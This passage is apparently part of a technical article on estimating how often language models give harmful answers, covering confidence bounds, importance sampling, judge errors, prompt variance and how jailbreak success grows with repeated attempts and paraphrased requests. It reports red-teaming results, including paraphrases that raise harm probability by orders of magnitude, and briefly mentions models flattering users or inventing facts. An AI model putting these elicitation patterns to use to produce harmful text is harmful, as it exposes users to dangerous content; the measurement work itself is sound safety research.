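Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true p(x) at least 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report an interval for the same estimate in a footnote, but give its upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is almost certainly a misprint for 1.8 × 10⁻³, because the whole interval would otherwise lie below the estimate of 10⁻³.

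With ten observed failures, the exact confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. That is usually precise enough for an analyst who only needs the order of magnitude.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Broadwater points out that if shared server conditions make answers fail together, the interval understates the true uncertainty. A tester can reduce the problem by using a fresh seed for every draw and spreading the draws over different times of day.

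### When every answer is safe

If none of the answers is harmful, K / n is zero, and zero is the wrong number to put in a fault tree for a model that samples. What the tester can do is rule out large values of p(x). The chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Any larger p(x) would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

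| Safe answers in a row | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00030 |

The rule works poorly for very small samples, which also provide little evidence about p(x). After five safe answers, p(x) could still be as high as 0.45, so it should not be surprising that 790 of the 4,923 Qwen prompts with five safe answers later failed.

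Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to 257 of the 313 requests in 10,000 draws per request. For each of those 257, the 95% upper confidence bound on p(x) is 0.0003. The confidence level applies to each request separately, so a few of them may have a p(x) above 0.0003.

Establishing a very low bound on p(x) is expensive. Broadwater put the cost of drawing and grading 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about $0.95 per model. At that price, 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests would cost about $260. Showing that p(x) is below one in a million takes 3 million safe answers per request, which would cost about $79,000 for the same 313 requests. These prices are for small models, and large models can cost far more per answer.

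### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a rare failure from fewer draws. The tester takes the answers from a second model, called the proposal, which someone has made likelier to fail, and then corrects for the switch. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal gives answer y. From n such answers, the estimate of p(x) for the original model is

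(1 / n) Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)] h(x, yᵢ)

The weight of an answer is the ratio P / Q. If the proposal gives an answer 500 times as often as the original model does, the answer's weight is 1/500. The tester can compute both probabilities because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly p(x). To find the average contribution of one draw, we multiply each answer's contribution by its probability under the proposal and add up:

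Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × h(x, y) = Σ P(y | x) h(x, y) = p(x)

Q cancels, whatever the proposal is, as long as it can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

Suppose the original model fails with probability 0.001 and the proposal with probability 0.5, and every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 500 draws from the proposal, about 250 answers are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.001, with a relative error of about 4.5%. The same number of draws from the original model has a 61% chance of containing no failures. In this ideal case, ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 draws, a thousand times as many, to reach a 4.5% relative error.

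Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling. This reduction is much smaller than the ideal because real answers have very different weights, and a few heavy ones can dominate the sum. In their main test, estimates from 1,000 proposal draws generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws. They say that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. They also used the method to estimate how often two of the models flatter the user or invent facts when asked harmless but leading questions. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

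An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single experiment. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of one kind. The original model gives this kind with a total probability of 0.0005, but the proposal gives it only once in 100,000 draws. An experiment with 500 draws will miss it 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the remaining 0.5% of experiments, one such answer turns up with a weight of 50 and adds 0.1 to the estimate. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every tester would get one that is too low and couldn't tell from the data.

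This matters most for the smallest probabilities, which are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues excluded from their main comparison every request with no failures in 10,000 ordinary draws. For some requests the method gives far smaller values, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which ordinary sampling could not confirm. Such a figure is safer to read as "very small" than to use as a probability in a fault tree.

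### When the judge is wrong

The intervals so far cover only the luck of the draw. They leave out the judge's mistakes, which more draws don't fix. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the relation as follows:

P(flagged) = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge catches 76% of harmful answers (its true positive rate, or TPR) and mistakenly flags 0.1% of safe ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). If the prompt's true failure probability p(x) is 0.01, the judge flags 0.86% of answers, which is close to the true 1%. If p(x) is 0.0001, it flags 0.11%, about eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of the flags are false. A tester therefore can't measure a p(x) well below the judge's false positive rate without checking the flags.

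False flags also add up over many draws. If the false positive rate is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 safe answers is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At first sight, this could account for most of the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B.

Their figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests otherwise. If every flag on that model's answers was a mistake, the judge would need a false positive rate of about one in 50,000 for flags to reach 17.9% of requests. At that rate, false flags would also reach 17.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, and bringing the total to 74.0% would take real failures on at least 68% of requests. This argument assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' safe answers, which may not hold. It also doesn't rule out that the Olmo-3-7B figure itself consists largely of false flags.

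Measuring an automated judge's error rates requires people to grade the same answers. In the AIR-Bench study, one author graded 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Broadwater and Broadwater report that the human and the judge agreed on 80.0% of them. The judge flagged 76.0% of the answers that the human called unsafe, and 81.1% of the answers it flagged were unsafe by the human's standard, so about one flag in five was wrong. This hardly matters for a prompt with 40 flags in 150 answers, but if a prompt has a single flag, its only recorded failure could be an error.

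The choice of judge can matter more than the number of samples. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, and drew 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. They used three automated judges to count the requests that received at least one harmful answer. A keyword check, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no listed refusal phrase, gave 100%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, and a larger language model following written grading instructions gave 50%. An informal reading by one author gave about 42%.

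The keyword check did so badly partly because some answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. Judge error doesn't explain the whole effect, though. With one answer per request, all three judges found no failures on the same 50 requests. With a hundred answers per request, the strictest automated judge found failures on 50% of them, and the informal reading roughly supports that figure.

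Judges can also disagree because they define failure differently. On the 90 prompts at temperature zero, Broadwater found that 5.4% of Gemma's answers were harmful, but 19.5% were failures if answers that merely failed to refuse also counted. For GPT-OSS-20B the same change raised the rate only from 1.3% to 1.7%. Gemma's failure rate was therefore four times as high as GPT-OSS-20B's under the first definition and eleven times as high under the second. The definition should match the top event of the fault tree. If that event is "harmful text reaches a user", an answer that fails to refuse but contains nothing harmful doesn't count.

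False flags take little work to remove when failures are rare. If a judge flags 15 of 10,000 answers, a person can read all 15. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the other 9,985. If a person reads 1,000 of those and finds nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, by the rule of three. Zero flags in 10,000 answers therefore support an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure probability only if the judge catches nearly every harmful answer. If it catches 76% of them, the bound rises to about 0.0004.

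Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors. It gives a faster estimate of how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including false flags.

### Applying the figures to larger models

Almost all of these measurements come from small open models. The exception, in Broadwater's comparison, is GPT-4o, a commercial model well behind the strongest models of 2026.

The small models show that size is a poor guide to p(x), so a larger model won't necessarily have a lower one. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are about the same size, yet one gave a harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and the other to 17.9%. Differences in safety training are a more likely explanation, and a commercial developer's training may be better or worse than either model's. Angell and colleagues also tested only single messages to models that answer without a written chain of thought, whereas many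 current products hold long conversations and reason before they answer.

The counting methods work on any model a tester can query, including a closed one behind a paid service. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues carried it out, needs access to the model's internal parameters, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. An outside analyst who needs p(x) for a commercial product has to draw outputs from that product, under its own system prompt and settings. If the analyst can afford 1,000 draws per prompt, the lowest upper bound they can reach is 0.003.

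## Separating sampling risk from differences between prompts

To separate sampling risk from differences between prompts, consider three invented populations of prompts, each with a mean failure probability of 0.01:

- Uniform: every prompt has p(x) = 0.01.
- Spread: p(x) varies widely, and most prompts are far safer than the mean.
- All-or-nothing: 1% of prompts fail every time, and the rest never fail.

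In the spread population, p(x) follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Writing p for p(x), the density of a Beta distribution is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. Its mean is a / (a + b). For a given mean, a large a + b packs the values closely around it, and a small a + b pushes most of them towards 0 or 1. The spread population has a = 0.1 and b = 9.9. Half of its prompts have p below 0.00006, and only 18% have p above the mean of 0.01. The riskiest 2.4% of prompts, those with p above 0.1, produce 39% of the harmful answers.

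The other two populations are limits of the same family with the mean held at 0.01. We get the uniform population as a + b grows without bound, and the all-or-nothing population as a + b shrinks towards 0.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose we pick a prompt at random from the traffic and draw one answer. Let Y be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and let m be the mean failure probability. Since Y² = Y, the variance of Y is m(1 − m), which is 0.0099 in all three populations.

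The law of total variance splits this figure into a part that comes from sampling and a part that comes from differences between prompts:

m(1 − m) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The proof takes three steps:

1. For a fixed prompt, the variance of Y is p(1 − p). Its average over all prompts is m minus the mean of p².
2. The variance of p across prompts is the mean of p² minus m².
3. When we add the two, the mean of p² cancels and leaves m − m².

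| Population | Mean of p² | Sampling variance | Prompt variance | Prompt share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0% |
| Spread | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 | 9% |
| All-or-nothing | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0099 | 100% |

A small prompt share is not evidence that the prompts are alike. In the spread population, the share is only 9% even though some prompts are thousands of times riskier than others. When failures are rare, sampling tends to account for most of the variance. If no prompt has p above 0.1, the mean of p² is at most 0.1 × m, so sampling accounts for at least 90% of the variance, even if most prompts have p = 10⁻¹².

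### Two answers to the same prompt

A tester who draws one answer per prompt cannot tell the three populations apart, no matter how many prompts they test. Each answer is harmful with probability 0.01, independently of the others, so the number of harmful answers has the same binomial distribution in all three.

A second answer to each prompt separates them. These are the expected results for 10,000 prompts with two answers each:

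| Population | Both harmful | One harmful | Neither harmful | Repeat-failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 198 | 9,801 | 0.01 |
| Spread | 10 | 180 | 9,810 | 0.1 |
| All-or-nothing | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1 |

Every row contains 200 harmful answers, but they fall on different numbers of prompts. The last column gives the repeat-failure probability, r, which is the chance that a second answer to the same prompt is harmful given that the first one was. Both answers are harmful with probability p² for a fixed prompt, so

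r = mean of p² / m

In the spread population, a second failure is ten times as likely as a first, because a prompt that has failed once is probably one of the risky ones. Among prompts that have failed once, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1.1 and 9.9, which has a mean of 0.1.

The formula r = m + ρ(1 − m) links the two tables, where ρ is the prompt share of the variance, also called the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes ρ as a measure of how consistently an AI agent performs over repeated trials, and classes anything below 0.50 as poor reliability. That threshold is not very useful for rare harms, because the spread population's ρ of 0.09 would count as poor even though the population has ten times as many double failures as independence would predict.

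Two answers per prompt are not enough to determine the full distribution of p across prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts have p = 0.1 and the others never fail. This population also has m = 0.01 and r = 0.1, so pairs of answers cannot distinguish it from the spread population. A third answer can help distinguish them, because after two failures the next answer is harmful with probability 0.1 in this population and 0.175 in the spread one. The probability is higher in the spread population because the prompts that fail twice tend to be those with the highest p.

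### Estimating the repeat-failure probability

Suppose a tester draws K answers to each prompt, and k of the answers to a given prompt are harmful. The estimate of r is

Σ k(k − 1) / [(K − 1) Σ k]

where both sums run over the prompts. In words, the tester takes each harmful answer in turn, looks at the K − 1 other answers to the same prompt, and works out what fraction of all those other answers were harmful too.

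The formula uses an unbiased estimate of p² for each prompt, k(k − 1) / [K(K − 1)]. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives this estimate in a more general form. Squaring k / K instead gives p² + p(1 − p) / K on average, which is too high. In the uniform population, where every prompt has the same p, using this square with five answers per prompt raises the mean of p² from 0.0001 to 0.0021 and the estimate of r from 0.01 to 0.21, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the prompts differed greatly.

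Testing more prompts does not help, because every prompt adds the same bias. Wang found a related problem with MATH500, a set of 500 maths questions. With five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of how much the questions varied had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The AIR-Bench study by Broadwater and Broadwater allows a rough estimate of r on a safety benchmark. With five answers to each of 5,694 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave about 2,135 unsafe answers on 771 prompts, an average of 2.77 per failing prompt. Averaging over unsafe answers instead of prompts gives more weight to prompts with many unsafe answers, so that average is at least 2.77 and the estimate of r is at least (2.77 − 1) / 4, or 0.44. For Gemma 3n E4B, with 0.63% of answers unsafe and 84 failing prompts, the same calculation gives at least 0.28, about 45 times the mean failure rate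 of 0.63%.

The uniform population therefore describes both models poorly on this benchmark. But these figures are not values of r for a product, because the temperature was only 0.2, which tends to push p towards 0 or 1, and the benchmark prompts are not real traffic. A judge that makes the same mistake on every answer to a prompt would also raise the estimate of r.

The all-or-nothing population fits no better. Each of the same two models failed on many more prompts when the authors drew 150 answers, which could not happen if every failing prompt failed every time. Larsen found that, averaged over four models, 24.9% of harmful requests switched between refusal and compliance when the random seed or temperature changed.

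### Dividing a testing budget

How many prompts to test, and how often to repeat each, depends on which number the tester wants. With N prompts and K answers to each, the estimate of the mean failure probability has variance

variance of p / N + mean of p(1 − p) / (N × K)

If the total number of answers, N × K, is fixed, the second term is fixed, and only a larger N can reduce the first. Collecting one answer to each of as many prompts as possible therefore gives the most precise estimate of the mean. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 runs, in which results vary five times as much between tasks as between repeated trials of one task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each.

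*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget to ask more questions and, once those ran out, to vary the prompt wording.

Estimating r requires at least two answers to some prompts. The next table gives approximate relative standard errors for the spread population, assuming a budget of 10,000 answers.

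| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Error in the mean | Error in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | no estimate |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10% | 41% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 12% | 27% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 13% | 25% |
| 20 | 500 | 16% | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 31% | 44% |

Repeats help estimate r because it depends on pairs of answers, and ten answers to one prompt contain 45 pairs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same trade-off for model judges, where extra repeats reduce the noise in a squared quantity and extra items reduce the effect of differences between items. In the spread population, five to twenty answers per prompt work about equally well for r, and using five makes the mean only slightly less precise.

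A tester can do better still by working in two stages. The tester first draws one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, which gives about 100 failures, and then sends only the failing prompts again, ten times each. Each prompt reaches the second stage with probability p, so the share of harmful answers among the second-stage answers alone estimates r. For the spread population, this takes about 11,000 answers, with relative errors of about 10% for the mean and 13% for r. Someone should check the first-stage flags by hand, since falsely flagged answers would bring safe prompts into the second stage and lower the estimate of r.

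*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) develops a general method for deciding how much of an evaluation to devote to new tasks and how much to repeating selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6% for the same number of outputs (1,100).

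When the set of prompts is fixed, the only choice left is K, the number of times to run each one. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a rule from Miller (2024) to increase K until the average variance within a question, divided by K, is far below the variance between questions. For the spread population, 0.009 / K should be far below 0.0009, so K should be well above 10. The paper suggests finding K from a pilot of 100 questions with ten runs each. That may be enough for measuring accuracy, but at a failure rate of 0.01 the pilot would produce only about ten failures, too few to estimate either variance well.

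### What the studies have measured

Most studies that separate the two sources measure accuracy or writing quality, so they say little directly about rare harms.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that sampling noise usually exceeded question noise. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. These figures describe the gap in score between two models answering the same questions, so they don't show that differences between prompts are unimportant for a single model. The same questions are hard for similar models, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty. A fault tree must account for the full variation in a single model.

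Wang finds that a single model's accuracy on individual questions is close to a Beta distribution with a + b = 1. The prompt share of the variance in any Beta population is 1 / (a + b + 1), so sampling and question differences each contribute half here. If harmful answers followed the same pattern with a mean of 0.01, r would be about 0.505. Nobody has shown that they do, and Wang warns that all of the data come from tests of correctness. But the lower bound of 0.44 from AIR-Bench makes a value near one half plausible for some models. If so, the spread population, with r = 0.1, is a mild example.

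On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature could therefore make repeated failures on the same prompt much more likely, even if the mean failure probability doesn't change.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and drew 100 answers from each model for each wording. They then counted the ideas and scored their originality.

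| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

For the number of ideas, the third figure is the remainder after subtracting the other three from 100%. An analyst working with a fixed model can drop the first row and rescale the rest. Sampling then accounts for about 18% of the variance in originality but 69% of the variance in the number of ideas. Both measures scored the same answers, so the split depends on what is being scored and could be different again for harmfulness.

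Messing studied safety scores for 141 answers that four commercial models gave to 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Which of three models served as judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between the answers accounted for 20.8%, and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. This experiment cannot show how much sampling contributes to harm, because the answers were fixed in advance. It does suggest that an analyst should use the same judge or panel of judges for every answer that goes into an estimate of r.

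NIST, the US standards agency, has also adopted this kind of analysis. In its report AI 800-3, it uses statistical models to separate the sources of variance in the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies very small language models with greedy decoding, so a given input produces a chosen target token either every time or never. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate the share of random inputs that produce the token. They ran more than 4 billion random inputs to find the true values, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would probably not find such a token even once.

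Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton used it to sample the relevant inputs more often, while Angell and colleagues later kept the input fixed and sampled harmful answers more often. A product that receives varied prompts and samples its answers has both sources of risk, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

### What counts as the same prompt

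So far, "prompt" has meant an exact text, but users often ask for the same thing in different words. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in all. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four requests in the set. The paraphrases were not jailbreaks and generally kept the original meaning.

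Some paraphrases changed the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest paraphrase, an increase of about two million times. For the same request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

The smallest of these numbers are importance-sampling estimates, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But ordinary sampling confirms that the effect is large. The researchers took 100 of the requests and, for each, drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

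| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The right-hand column shows what a persistent user might find after trying many wordings. A typical paraphrase is probably much less risky than the worst of 25, so the table does not show that rewording usually makes a request more dangerous.

With differences this large, the split of variance between sampling and prompts depends on whether the analyst counts paraphrases as one prompt or as many. Suppose every request has 25 possible wordings, and users choose among them at random. One wording fails with probability 0.25 and the other 24 never fail, so the mean failure probability is 0.25 / 25 = 0.01.

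| What counts as a prompt | Sampling variance | Prompt variance | Repeat-failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exact wording | 0.0075 | 0.0024 | 0.25 |
| Each request, in any wording | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.01 |

For the same product and users, the split between sampling risk and differences between prompts depends on what counts as a prompt. If each wording is a separate prompt, failure probabilities differ a lot between prompts. If all wordings of a request count as one prompt, every request has the same failure probability of 0.01, and the variance due to wording becomes part of the sampling term.

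Both values of r are correct, but they measure different things. After a failure, resending the same text fails again with probability 0.25, while asking again in a new, randomly chosen wording fails with probability 0.01. The analyst should therefore define a prompt as whatever stays the same between attempts. For software that resends requests automatically, that is usually the exact text. If the system prompt includes the current time, the tester should let the time vary between repeats, as it would in the product.

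A tester can estimate the repeat-failure probability both for resending a prompt and for rewording it. The tester takes several wordings of each request and samples at least two answers to each wording. Pairs of answers to the same wording give the estimate for resending, and pairs from different wordings of the same request give the estimate for rewording. The rewording estimate applies to real users only if the tester's wordings resemble theirs.

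A study that samples only one answer per wording cannot separate sampling noise from the effect of the wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions in ways that did not change the correct answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or personas. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in accuracy for most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers ran each version only once, so these figures include any sampling noise, and the paper describes them as an upper bound on the effect of wording. In an extreme case, a model might have the same 50% chance of answering each version of a question correctly. Its results would still vary between versions, and this method would attribute all of that variation to the wording.

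Messing's figures for MMLU look very different, with prompt wording contributing only 2.7% of the variance. This is partly because he compared just four versions of the prompt and kept the task and answer format the same. His percentages also refer to the variance of the average score, in which much of the noise on individual questions cancels out, whereas Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual answers.

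Paraphrases also add less information about new requests than the same number of unrelated requests would. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that produces many problems from each template. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. With a fixed number of templates, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

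The paper recommends widening the usual confidence interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of variants per source and ρ is their correlation. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.74, the interval should be 4.3 times as wide. The correlation between paraphrases of a harmful request may well be lower, because their risks differ so much, but a tester has to measure it before treating the paraphrases as independent prompts.

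The same problem affects a forecast by Angell and colleagues. They used the risks of 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. They appear to have split the paraphrases individually at random. If so, almost every request had wordings in both groups, and the result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all 25 paraphrases of a request in the same group.

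## How risk grows with repeated queries

A product that has answered a thousand requests may have received a thousand different prompts, or one prompt a thousand times. If the mean failure probability is 0.01, the expected number of harmful answers is ten in both cases. But the probability of at least one harmful answer can be very different, and that probability is the relevant one when a single harmful answer is enough to cause the top event.

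### Many prompts or many repeats

Suppose n prompts arrive, each an independent pick from the traffic, and the software draws one answer to each. Let m be the mean failure probability. Before anyone knows which prompt has arrived, its answer will be safe with probability 1 − m, however much p(x) varies between prompts. The answers are independent of each other, so

P(at least one harmful answer to n prompts) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

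Only the mean appears in this formula. For all three example populations, the chance is 9.6% for ten prompts and nearly 100% for 1,000.

Now suppose one prompt arrives n times, because a user keeps trying or because software resends it. If every attempt starts a new conversation with a fresh seed, then for a prompt with failure probability p,

P(at least one harmful answer in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

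An analyst who doesn't know which prompt will arrive repeatedly needs the average of this over prompts. It is tempting to put m in place of p, but the result is too high whenever n is at least 2 and p varies between prompts. The proof takes four steps:

1. As a function of p, (1 − p)ⁿ is a curve that bends upwards, so it never goes below any of its tangent lines.
2. The tangent at p = m therefore gives (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ − n(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹(p − m) for every prompt.
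3. The average of p − m is zero, so averaging over prompts removes the last term. The mean of (1 − p)ⁿ is at least (1 − m)ⁿ.
4. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality, so the mean of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of p. The spread population has a variance of 0.0009, so its chance of at least one failure in two attempts is 0.0190 instead of 0.0199. Extra attempts cannot make a failure less likely, so the average chance is never below m. It equals this minimum in the all-or-nothing population and reaches its maximum in the uniform population.

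| Attempts at one prompt | Uniform | Spread | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |

We get the figures for the spread population by following a prompt from one attempt to the next. After i safe answers, p has a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 + i, so the next answer is harmful with probability 0.1 / (10 + i). That is 0.01 on the first attempt, 0.005 after ten safe answers and about 0.0001 after 1,000. Multiplying the probabilities of a safe answer at each attempt gives the probability that every answer is safe, which is 0.930 for ten attempts and 0.627 for 1,000. The probability of a harmful answer falls because a prompt that has produced only safe answers is more likely to be one with a low p, not because the prompt itself becomes safer.

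The harmful answers are also concentrated in a minority of prompts. With 1,000 attempts at each prompt from the spread population, the expected number of harmful answers per prompt is still ten, but 63% of prompts produce none and the other 37% produce an average of about 27.

The AIR-Bench study by Broadwater and Broadwater shows how much assuming the same failure probability for every prompt can overstate the risk of repeated queries on real prompts. About 7.5% of Qwen's answers were unsafe. If every prompt had shared that failure probability, 32% of prompts would have failed at least once in five attempts, and practically all of them in 150. The actual shares were 13.5% and 27.3%.

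Real traffic usually mixes the two situations. If N independently picked prompts arrive k times each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − [mean of (1 − p)ᵏ]ᴺ

For the spread population, 100 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer if they come from 100 different prompts, 51% if they come from ten prompts repeated ten times each, and 22% if they all come from one prompt. A traffic log that records only the number of requests is therefore not enough to calculate the risk.

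### Exponential on each prompt, a power law on average

Measurements show a slow rise like the one in the spread population. Brown and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics problems repeatedly in 2024, and Hughes and colleagues repeatedly tried to get harmful answers from commercial models. If a correct solution or a harmful answer counts as a success, the negative logarithm of the average success rate within n attempts fell as a power law in both cases, in proportion to n^(−a) for some positive a. Once most problems have had a success, this negative logarithm is almost equal to the share that haven't.

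In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. They found that the chance of no success in n attempts fell exponentially on each item, while most of the averages across items followed a power law. They point out that the power law looks wrong at first, because if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which soon drops far below any power law.

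The exponential curves are weaker evidence for independence than they look. Brown and colleagues calculated the success rate for every n from the total number of successes on a problem. If Schaeffer and colleagues did the same for single items, the curves would have been close to exponential even if the successes had come in bursts.

Their explanation of the power law depends on the prompts with very small p. After n attempts, nearly all prompts with p well above 1/n have failed at least once, while few with p well below 1/n have. So the share that has never failed is roughly the share with p below 1/n. In the spread population, 66% of prompts have p below 0.001, and 63% never fail in 1,000 attempts. As n grows, the chance of having never failed drops exponentially fast for each prompt in turn, but there are always more prompts with even smaller p.

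The average follows a power law only if there are enough of these prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near zero is close to C × p^(a − 1), with C and a positive, then for large n

share of prompts with no failure ≈ C × Γ(a) × n^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this shape near zero. A Beta distribution has it, with the same a as in its formula. For the spread population, the right-hand side is about 1.25 × n^(−0.1), which gives 0.627 at n = 1,000. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten leaves 79% of the surviving prompts still without a failure.

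If every prompt has a p of at least some positive minimum, there is no power law. If that minimum is 0.001, the expected share of prompts without a failure after n attempts is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is less than 0.005% after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law. It gave a harmful answer to all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no extremely resistant requests to slow the rise in its average success rate, which was faster than any power law.

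At the other extreme, if some prompts in a population have p = 0, the risk levels off below 100%. In the all-or-nothing population, it levels off immediately, at 1%.

Ordinary traffic may not follow a power law even though these benchmarks do. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern might be common in published results because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to data that form neat patterns. Neither reason applies to the prompts that a product's users send.

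### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Using 100 attempts per prompt to forecast the failure rate over 1,000 works badly if the tester estimates p for each prompt as its share of harmful answers, puts that into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and averages the results. A prompt with no failures in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero and never fails in the forecast, while a prompt with a single failure gets 0.01 and almost certainly fails within 1,000. In the spread population, 22% of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts would also be 22%, when the true figure is 37%.

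Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a distribution to all the prompts together instead. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, so the number of failures on each prompt follows what statisticians call a Beta-binomial distribution. The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each prompt and count the failures.
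2. Find the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable.
3. Let F(n) be the share of prompts that failed at least once in n attempts. Forecast the share for a larger number N as F(N) = 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n / N)ᵃ.

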